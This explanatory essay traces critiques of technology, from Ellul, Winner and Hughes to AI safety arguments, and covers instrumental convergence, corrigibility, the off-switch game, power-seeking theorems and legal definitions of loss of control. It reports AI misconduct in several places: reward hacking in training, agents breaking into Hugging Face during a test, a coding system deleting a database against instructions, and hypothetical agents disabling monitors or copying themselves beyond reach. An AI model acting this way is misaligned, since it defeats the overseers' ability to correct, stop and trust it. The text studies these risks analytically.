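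The car is a test of all three beliefs. The engineer who designs a gearbox may know little about the braking software, and nothing about why the ring road jams at five o'clock, so no maker understands the whole. People have firm control over the vehicle but not over the traffic. As for neutrality, people can choose not to drive, but once shops and employers have moved to places with large car parks, those who don't drive have trouble reaching them. Brey (2005) describes general agreement in technology studies that a new technology often brings significant changes in behaviour, social roles and institutions, which a mere means to a chosen end would not do.

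Winner described several ways this can happen. In technological drift, many deliberate choices add up to a result that nobody chose. American families in the 1920s bought cars for their own convenience. Tram companies lost passengers and cut services, which gave more families a reason to buy a car, while new housing spread to places the trams had never served. No electorate ever voted for a city where people need a car for everyday shopping. Winner was unwilling to call such results simply accidental, because people plan for what they want from a device and seldom plan to prevent its other effects.

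Winner's technological imperative is a conditional necessity. A technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. Cars need paved roads, filling stations, refineries, driving tests and traffic courts, and refineries in turn need pipelines and a supply of oil. A society has to build all this only because it chose to have cars. However, people can easily mistake a policy for a necessity. Cars need somewhere to park, but most American cities also required developers to provide a fixed number of spaces with each new building. People still drive in Buffalo, New York, which abolished that requirement across the city in 2017.

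Reverse adaptation goes further, because people change what they want to match the means they have. A city builds roads so that its residents can reach work, shops and friends. Vehicle delays are easier to measure than those aims, and the American *Highway Capacity Manual* of 1965 gave engineers a scale for traffic from A (free-flowing) to F (breakdown). Many cities began to treat a good grade as the goal itself. In California, planners counted extra delay to drivers as environmental damage, so a bicycle lane could appear harmful and a wider road could count as a remedy. A court stopped San Francisco from adding bicycle lanes between 2006 and 2010 because the city had not studied their environmental effects.

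California also shows that people can undo a reverse adaptation. Its legislature passed a law in 2013 to replace the old measure, and since July 2020 planners have had to assess how much driving a project causes instead of how much it delays drivers. The correction took decades, but ordinary lawmaking was enough once somebody had identified the problem.

Winner thought that large organisations routinely bring about reverse adaptation. They gain control of their markets and influence the agencies that are supposed to regulate them, as Boeing did with the FAA. They look for missions that suit the equipment they already have, encourage the needs they supply, and use real or invented crises to justify expansion. People in organisations do all of these things, and one could in principle name the managers responsible, so Melman's objection has less force against Winner than against Ellul.

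His account has two weaknesses. Drift isn't unique to technology, since nobody planned English spelling either. And a change in what people want is not always an adaptation to a machine. Some families who moved to the suburbs found that they liked having a garden and a long drive home. A critic who calls this reverse adaptation needs a way to distinguish preferences people would keep if they had alternatives from those they hold only because the alternatives have gone.

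### Taking things away in order to learn

Winner proposed a method that could help with this, although he offered it for a broader purpose. He called it "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, but he meant it as a way of finding things out and said he was not recommending that people smash machines. A group would agree in advance to do without some technique or device for a time. They would note what they missed and which habits broke down, then decide whether to take it back and in what form. Winner also thought people could learn from breakdowns if, instead of repairing a failed system at once, they left it for a while and studied what had come to depend on it.

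Stockholm did something similar in 2006, though not on Winner's advice. The city charged drivers to cross into the centre for about seven months and then stopped. Traffic across the boundary fell by roughly a fifth during the trial and rose again when it ended. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but in September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back, so many had evidently misjudged how much they would mind it.

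A smaller experiment would have taught them less. A single family that gives up its car for a month still lives in a city built for cars, so it doesn't learn what a city with fewer cars would be like. The method therefore works best for systems that a whole community can safely suspend for a short time, and is poorly suited to systems such as a hospital's power supply.

Winner wanted designers to take dependence into account from the start. He thought technologies should be easy to alter and understandable to people outside the profession, and that the better of two designs is the one that makes people less dependent on it. He compared technologies to laws because both set lasting conditions for how people live. By that comparison, people who live under a design should have a say in it.

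### The objection that people shape technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course of its own and that society changes as a result. In the 1980s, sociologists challenged the first claim by studying how particular inventions got their form.

The best-known example is the bicycle. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described how different groups viewed the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Athletic young men saw it as fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous and considered the height of its front wheel a fault. People also disagreed about the air-filled tyre. Its supporters first offered it as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders using it began to win. The low bicycle with two equal wheels came to look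 like the natural design only after these disputes had died down.

If people disagreed about what a bicycle was for, no calculation could identify the most efficient one until they had settled the argument. This is a problem for Ellul's claim that technical choices are automatic. More generally, critics who call technology autonomous may be drawing attention away from the people who made the decisions and profited from them.

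The sociologists' approach can also go too far. Brey notes that in its strict form it reduces an artefact's properties to what social groups do and how they interpret it, which seems to rule out the artefact itself having any effect. But a motorway across a neighbourhood blocks pedestrians however they interpret it.

Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, names Winner among the philosophers who criticised social constructivism and Andrew Feenberg among those who drew on it. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, describes a position that joins the study of particular designs and public controversies to older, more sweeping criticism of technological civilisation. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Boiler explosions on American rivers killed thousands of people in the early nineteenth century, while owners resisted paying for safer boilers. In 1852 Congress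 imposed strict rules, and engineers then looked for the cheapest boiler that met them. Voters and lawmakers had changed what efficiency meant, and nobody now would call an unsafe boiler efficient because it saved money.

Winner replied to the sociologists in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He complained that they could explain how an invention got its shape but took little interest in how it then affected people's lives. Their method started from the groups that took part in the dispute over a design, so it overlooked anyone those groups had kept out. By studying inventions one at a time, they could miss a pattern common to all of them. They also would not say whether a result was good or bad. Some of these criticisms were soon out of date, as Bijker and others went on to write about power and politics, but the point about excluded groups remains strong.

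The objection seriously weakens automatism and any claim that nobody has a choice. It is much less effective against drift and reverse adaptation, which Winner already described as products of human choices. People may have chosen each step without anyone choosing the result.

### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes thought both sides were right about different periods in a technology's life. In his essay "Technological Momentum" (1994), he argued that society has more influence over a system while it is young and small, and that the system has more influence over society once it is old and large. He compared this to the momentum of a moving body. A mature system has mass, in the form of expensive buildings and machinery, trained specialists, and organisations whose members owe their careers to it. It also has a direction, which these people have reasons to maintain.

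Hughes had developed the idea of momentum in an earlier study of the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, the firm BASF learned to make ammonia by combining hydrogen with nitrogen at very high pressure. After the war it had highly specialised plants and engineers, and it looked for other uses for them. It made methanol, and then developed a process for making petrol from coal. This petrol cost far more than ordinary petrol. In December 1933 IG Farben, the combine BASF had joined, signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed the price. Hughes argued that the company's commitment to its process had helped draw it towards the regime. Its directors still chose to sign, so momentum does not excuse them, just as runaway technology did not excuse Speer.

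Unlike Ellul, Hughes thought that people could change the direction of a mature system if enough of its parts came under pressure together. American carmakers had for decades made large cars that used a lot of fuel. Within a few years in the 1970s, they faced an oil embargo, new pollution and fuel-economy laws, safety campaigners and Japanese competitors, and they changed their designs. Any one of these pressures alone probably would not have been enough.

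The account is persuasive partly because it is modest, but Hughes gave no measure of momentum, so a historian can always say afterwards that a system that changed had less momentum than people supposed. The Austrian reactor is an example. It was new and no town depended on it, but the money and the specialists were already in place, and the vote could easily have gone the other way.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a practical difficulty that follows from the same pattern. People could easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. In terms of a control loop, people sense problems poorly at first and have less power to intervene by the time they sense them well. Collingridge therefore advised people to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can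 correct cheaply, which is close to Winner's preference for designs that are easy to alter.

### Critics of AI in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers have applied this tradition to AI, and they are divided in the same way as earlier critics. In *Technique and Control*, Elwell (2026) returns to Ellul's own work and devotes three chapters to propaganda, which Ellul regarded as a technique for managing people. Heystee uses Ellul to argue, against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that technology is already out of control.

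The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner, has reached a wider public with *Against the Machine* (2025). His "Machine" resembles Ellul's technique but also includes money, state power, technology, and the belief that people should accept no limits. He argues that it has been separating people from their land, traditions and religion for centuries, and that AI is the latest stage. Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, takes seriously the idea that something spiritual and hostile is at work in these machines. No evidence could settle that, and readers can reject it without rejecting his history. His advice is mostly about how to live. He says people should decide which devices they will not use and keep to the decision, and some should give up digital technology altogether. A household that withdraws faces the same difficulty as the family without a car, because an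 employer or tax office that deals with people only online will not change for one household.

Other critics of AI distrust talk of a Machine. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), describes the pursuit of ever larger models as a choice made by a few people at OpenAI and its competitors, and compares the companies to colonial empires. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that the term "AI" helps companies sell automation that often works badly. For all three, as for Melman, control has been lost to other people, and the remedy is to take decisions away from them or refuse their products.

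Hughes's account gives a reason to think the second group is closer to right about a young industry than about an old one. While a few companies are still choosing what to build, who runs them matters a great deal. If offices, schools and hospitals later come to depend on the systems, replacing every director would change much less, because customers would insist that the new directors keep providing them.

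## Why do AI safety researchers think advanced AI could escape control?

People who depend on a technology may resist changes to it, but AI safety researchers worry that an AI system could itself resist correction. They call this active loss of control. The system would not have to be angry or conscious. In this argument, a system has a goal if it chooses actions based on how much it expects them to help bring about some result, as a chess program chooses moves that lead towards checkmate. Stopping the system may prevent that result, so a system able to foresee this could act to keep people from stopping it.

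### From Turing to Russell

In a 1951 BBC radio lecture, Alan Turing said that if machines came to think better than people, people might keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote the lecture in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and ask how hard it would be to follow his suggestion. Turning off the power is still the remedy most people think of first, but Turing had not considered whether an intelligent machine would disable the switch.

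In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener warned that a machine may act too fast for its owners to interfere, so they should be sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He illustrated this danger in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory.

According to *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, Wiener also thought a machine could beat its maker at any game where the player can know all the legal moves, score them by an unambiguous standard, and adjust its play to score higher. A draughts program written by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel had already learned to beat him.

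In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The nuclear industry improved its control rooms after Three Mile Island, but Good's argument suggests that people may not get a second attempt with a technology whose abilities grow that quickly.

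In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom built on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro to give a general reason to expect conflict between people and advanced AI. According to Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom made two main claims. The first is that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so people cannot assume an intelligent machine will be kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that the same intermediate steps help achieve very different final goals: staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. Even a machine built only to calculate digits of pi could use more computers and electricity, and might treat people as a threat or as raw material. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, although Gallow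 notes that he hedged most of his claims and never set out the argument in full.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blamed his own field for defining its task as building machines that pursue a fixed objective, and argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that researchers should stop building them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes his example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up the medical trials. Russell wanted machines to serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Hindustan Times reported that in November 2026 he was still asking AI companies how people could "retain power forever" over entities more powerful than themselves.

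### The argument in five steps

Researchers word the argument differently, but most versions rely on something like these premises:

1. Companies or governments will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Developers will not be able to specify those goals exactly, or train them into the systems exactly.
3. Instrumental convergence will give systems with many different goals reasons to avoid correction.
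4. Some of these systems will be capable enough to avoid it.
5. People may then have no way to regain control.

The conclusion depends on all of the premises, so doubt about any of them makes it less likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar argument with six premises. In 2021 he gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these gives about a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. These figures are one person's judgement, but they show that someone can find the argument alarming without thinking its conclusion is likely.

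The main reason to expect companies to build AI systems with goals is money. An assistant that can arrange a whole trip is worth more than one that answers questions about flights, and companies already sell AI agents for this kind of work. For this argument, a system is goal-directed if it keeps finding new ways to reach a result when the first one fails, whether or not it has desires. Gallow asks why an intelligent system must have desires, since software might manage someone's finances or direct air traffic without wanting anything, but the argument doesn't assume that it must.

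**Getting the goals wrong.** Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Thorstad gives examples from training, in which developers reward a system for good results. An agent rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering, because the reward was a poor substitute for what the developers wanted. Even a good reward can produce the wrong goal if something else coincides with it during training. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue keys as a goal, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

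People's beliefs can also distort the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that rewards often mix what people want with what they think will help them get it. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers may give high ratings to short calls because she thinks customers prefer them. A system trained on her ratings learns to end calls quickly, even if that leaves customers dissatisfied.

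These examples make some misalignment very likely, though they do not show that it will be severe. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that good enough safeguards can contain a misaligned system, so alignment is not the only way to keep control.

Russell's standard example of why an AI might resist correction is a robot told to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off, so staying on serves its goal. Retraining would also interfere with that goal, because a robot retrained to make tea would fetch less coffee. In principle, the example answers some sceptics' argument that a machine would never resist shutdown unless programmers gave it a drive to preserve itself, but it assumes a machine that models its own shutdown and has some means of preventing it. Russell similarly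 attributes the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents trying to do well in a test.

Ashby's law gives one reason for concern, because a system that plans around its supervisors can create problems they didn't anticipate. A capable system with the wrong goal might also behave well until it could resist successfully, since revealing its plans earlier would lead people to correct it. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* objects that some of Wiener's successors imagine an opponent like a horror-film monster that sees through every trap and escapes every container. If that were accurate, no safety research could help. The objection is fair against anyone who treats superhuman ability as unlimited. A real system would need computers and electricity, and might write software far better than people do but be unable to stop someone from cutting its power.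 Uuk and colleagues found that experiments on models available up to mid-2025 make loss of control only "weakly plausible", because the tests had serious limitations.

People usually recover control by trying again, as when someone at Three Mile Island finally shut the second valve. They would have no way to try again if an AI system had copied itself to computers beyond its developers' reach or locked them out of their own. Uuk and colleagues therefore consider a system that resists correction much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Whether the loss of control would be permanent also depends on whether people could do without the networks the system runs on.

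### Making a machine that accepts correction

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced this sense of the word in a 2015 paper, where they looked for a way to change a machine's goal so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before.

It is hard to design a machine that will reliably let people shut it down. Suppose a machine scores 10 points for finishing its task. If its designers award 12 for being shut down, it scores highest by pressing the switch itself or provoking someone else to press it. If they award 8, it scores highest by blocking the switch. At exactly 10, it scores the same either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this indifference was the best result Soares and his colleagues could obtain. An indifferent machine has no reason to block the switch or to protect it, so it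 might cut the wire while clearing a path for its work.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, modeled a robot with a different kind of goal. In their game, the robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has one action in mind and can take it at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by telling the human what it intends and waiting while she decides whether to press the off switch.

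Suppose that the robot estimates a probability of 0.7 that the action is worth +10 to the human and 0.3 that it is worth −10. Then the choices have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring to the human gains 3 because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot benefits because her decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If lightning tripped the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action's worth, so it would have a reason to protect itself against lightning but not against her.

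People make mistakes, though. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then

value of deferring = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−10) = 7 − 10e.

With an error rate of 0.1, deferring is worth 6 and is still the best choice. At 0.3 it is worth 4, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better by ignoring her. The threshold is 0.3 because a robot that always went ahead would be wrong 30% of the time. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, asking helps only if the human is wrong less often than that.

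More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, acting at once is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10 × (p − e). Deferring is better only when e is less than 1 − p.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless human | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
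| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what an action is worth gains nothing by deferring to its owner. If she made no mistakes, she would choose as the robot would, and any chance that she will make one is a reason to bypass her. This certainty requires more than knowing her goals. A robot that knew exactly what she wanted might still lack a fact that she knew, such as that the bottle it was about to empty held medicine, and would then gain by asking.

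Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error differently, assuming that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. This trade-off implies that a robot should sometimes disobey. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors unrealistic and solves the game without them.

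Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. A robot that learns well will also become more certain, which reduces its reason to defer. In a version of this difficulty that researchers call the problem of fully updated deference, the robot has learned everything it can from people, so any remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to consult them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation of their model, which is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human herself. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the human and the robot cannot see everything that matters.

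The largest gap is the starting assumption that the robot's goal is to benefit the human, which is why it defers to her. If training had given it some other goal, it could learn nothing useful from her decision, and uncertainty about her wishes would give it no reason to defer. The game therefore identifies a goal worth giving to a machine, but developers would still have to instill that goal, and under the premise about imperfect training they cannot do so exactly.

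### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to establish mathematically how general instrumental convergence is. They modelled an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, on average, over a range of reward functions R:

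POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

V(s, γ) is the greatest total reward the agent can expect under R, starting from s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. R(s) is subtracted because the agent cannot change the reward for the starting state. The fraction turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shut-down state with no way out has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other place and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

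Their main argument is based on counting how many reward functions would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. If an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is "off", and each state has a different reward, then "off" has the highest reward in a quarter of the possible arrangements of those rewards. In the other three quarters, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. With a thousand final states, it avoids shutdown in 99.9% of arrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

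The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can tell which one it is in.
- The agent's policy is optimal, which is rarely true of policies that real systems learn.
- For the main result about shutdown, only long-run average reward matters, and nobody can restart the agent.
- "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of the rewards, with every rearrangement counting equally.

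The counting assumption is the most questionable, because developers do not assign rewards at random. They could give a high reward for shutting down on request, although the trouble with the scores of 8, 10 and 12 suggests that this is easy to get wrong. Turner and colleagues wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that they did not yet understand when an agent's power-seeking takes power from others.

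Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that policies are optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found the same tendency to seek power in any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, and in many others that are "retargetable", roughly those that a change of settings can redirect from one outcome to another. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this result to trained systems "insofar as" they optimise their training reward.

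That condition may well be false. During training, rewards strengthen some of a system's tendencies and weaken others, and the finished system need not aim at reward, just as the key-collecting agent did not aim at opening chests. Turner came to think that his first paper had made this mistake, and that optimal policies were a misleading way to think about alignment. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he also criticized a related argument, which says that a trained system will probably "scheme", or hide its real aims until it can take power, because far more possible goals would lead it to scheme than not. Training does not pick goals at random, so counting the dangerous ones gives little idea of how likely training is to produce one.

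### Do random goals make a machine dangerous?

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence would have goals drawn at random, but still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He distinguishes between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a machine told to deliver milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources, since doing so would delay the milk. Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Having more money promotes the milk delivery compared with having less money, but not compared with going straight to the shop.

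Gallow then uses decision theory to work out what a perfectly rational agent with random goals would do. In a single choice between two actions, such as taking over a power station and writing a poem, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. But he finds that it tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, actions that leave it more choices later, and, in many situations, actions that preserve its present goals.

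The bias towards later choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. If an agent sees one prize a day for ten days, can take only one, and is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, it does best to let the first go nine times out of ten. The same reasoning explains why it would tend to keep its goals. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two later prizes, or accept new goals that would certainly make it take the first prize. Keeping its goals gives it two possible outcomes instead of one, so it keeps them about two times in three.

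Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as being safe or powerful. Suppose an agent can either play Russian roulette, and get the same offer again if it survives, or take a safe option that ends the game. Most of its possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent with random goals is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

The roulette example is logically sound, but it shows how strange random goals are. Nobody would train a machine to value an arbitrary sequence of events. Companies train systems to do tasks such as keeping a website running, and an agent can't keep doing that if it is destroyed. Gallow's results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that almost any goal would make a machine dangerous, but much weaker evidence about the goals developers are likely to produce. He says that finding out what those goals are will take empirical work.

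He also calls goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and it is the one that bears most directly on correction. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even this item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that giving up a goal is not in itself irrational, since the agent then no longer has that goal to fail at. For example, a woman who stops wanting to climb Everest makes no mistake by cancelling her training. A reply quoted in the online discussion of their paper is that AI systems may judge the whole future by their present preferences, as people roughly do. A mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her children, even though she would not miss the love afterwards. The reply seems right about the practical question, because a machine that cares about distant results could protect its goals even if rationality does not require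 it to.

### From wanting power to taking over

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument for catastrophe requires machines to pursue power so single-mindedly that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this. He would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anybody tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy its rivals, since it may give at least some weight to the welfare of their people.

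An instruction such as "cure cancer as quickly as possible" could go wrong if a machine had no other values, but Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would lack them. He gave that goal to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that models trained on nearly the whole range of human knowledge are much less likely to misunderstand a goal than a simple agent in a game about keys.

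A system's refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task, with tools and a target to meet. A system can also identify what people object to without giving their objections enough weight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on far more capable models than GPT-4o, and those models could presumably have explained why people disapprove of hacking. Still, Thorstad is right that small-scale examples of misalignment do not show that a system would sacrifice humanity's future.

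Thorstad's standard is much higher than a loss of control requires. An AI agent could care about human welfare and still disable a monitoring program that was slowing it down, as an honest employee might prop open a fire door to save time. Its operators would then be unable to correct it, even if only until they noticed. Thorstad does not doubt that some misalignment may arise and escape detection, and even a slightly misaligned agent may have a reason to get around its monitor if doing so has little downside.

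## How do laws, reports and researchers define loss of control over AI?

If an AI agent disables its monitor for an hour, its operators have lost control of it under some current definitions and are far from losing it under others. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information could reveal loss of control, called the term "poorly defined to date". The broadest usage includes a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules, while nobody has yet seen a case that fits the narrowest. Governments have nevertheless begun to use the term in laws and official guidance, so its meaning affects what AI companies have to look for and report.

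### Can people get control back?

The most widely quoted definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by 29 governments. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) coming to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changes the last condition to regaining control being "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a framework for responding to such events.

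The change affects which cases qualify. Suppose an AI system has copied itself into all of a country's data centres, and engineers know that shutting them down for a week would remove it. This case fits the 2026 wording better than the earlier one, because the path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly. Now suppose a system locks its operators out, and nobody knows what to do for a day, until a technician finds an old password that still works. That day fits the 2025 wording but not the 2026 one, because regaining control turned out to cost almost nothing. The new wording makes events easier to classify afterwards, but harder while they are happening, since people may not learn the cost of recovery until the end.

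*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) still uses the phrase about having no clear path. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has no such condition. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so a loss lasting ten minutes could qualify. Barrett and colleagues quote the rest of the passage, which lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

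*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the American Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a situation in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to an earlier safe state. The report grades the danger on warning levels from 0 to 5 and proposes seven warning signs, such as deception and acquiring resources without permission.

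Much of the disagreement about whether loss of control has already happened stems from these different definitions. The 2026 Safety Report concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of causing it and that there was too little evidence to tell when they would be, according to Computer Weekly. Casper and Mindermann also consider present abilities insufficient, although their document came from a meeting in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. By the Code's wording, people have arguably been losing control of AI for some time. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, point out that a user cannot reliably direct a system that cheats on a test. They also mention a coding system that wiped a company's entire database after being told to change nothing. Whether that case counts as loss of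 control depends on the definition used.

### How capable the system must be, and what people lose

Definitions also differ over how capable a system must be before people can lose control of it. Stix and colleagues found some works that require an AI more intelligent than humans, and others that refer explicitly to superintelligence. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 report for the US State Department, describes a system so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain it. Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which sets no fixed threshold because what is sufficient depends on the people and safeguards the machine faces.

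Laws classify AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, which avoids having to judge their intelligence. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, applies above 10²⁶. These thresholds are fairly easy to apply, but they indicate little about what a system can do once it can spend money and contact suppliers. An agent running on a much smaller model can also fail to stop when told, and neither rule would cover it.

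Some definitions refer to a loss of oversight instead of control. A 2025 report on emergency preparedness from the American research institute RAND, which Stix and colleagues quote, describes situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Oversight and control often go together, but people can have one without the other. If an AI agent keeps booking the wrong train and the traveller cancels each booking in time, she has oversight of the agent but can't get it to book the ticket she wants. An office that leaves an agent to file invoices overnight with nobody watching has no oversight during those hours, but the staff still get the result they want as long as nothing goes wrong.

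### Harm, and whose control counts

SB 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. It doesn't define the phrase, but it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. RAND's definition requires consequences that could be catastrophic, and the definition from scientists at the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai also includes catastrophic and existential risks. The definitions in the EU's Code and the Safety Report do not mention harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* nevertheless interprets the Safety Report's 2026 wording as limited to catastrophic and existential cases. That does not quite follow, because a company might have to replace thousands of computers to remove an AI system whose worst effect was using their electricity.

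A definition that requires harm keeps trivial faults out of the statistics, but it makes loss of control partly a matter of luck. A driver whose brakes fail has lost control of the car whether it rolls into a hedge or a bus queue. Two AI agents could ignore the same command in the same way, one while ordering stationery and the other while dispensing drugs in a hospital, but only the second could qualify as a loss of control under SB 53.

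The Safety Report's definition requires a system to be outside "anyone's control", so it would not cover a company's AI agent that thieves have taken over, because the thieves control it. The theft could count under the definition that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use, which refers to the operator. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar question. The developer cannot change or withdraw copies that others have downloaded, but each person running a copy can switch it off. The EU's Code refers to humans losing the ability to shut down a model, but does not specify which humans.

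The broadest of these definitions is in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would have the US Department of Energy assess the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios, in which a system does any of seven things, including acting contrary to its designers' or operators' instructions, operating beyond the scope they intended, altering safety limits without authorisation, and subverting shutdown. Only the last item on the list, unpredictable behaviour, must be "harmful to humanity", although a court might apply that condition to all seven. If the condition doesn't apply to the other six, a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would meet the definition.

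### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 Safety Report distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In an active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In a passive loss, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or that people have too little incentive to oversee. Uuk and colleagues cite competitive pressure and strong trust in AI as reasons for such delegation.

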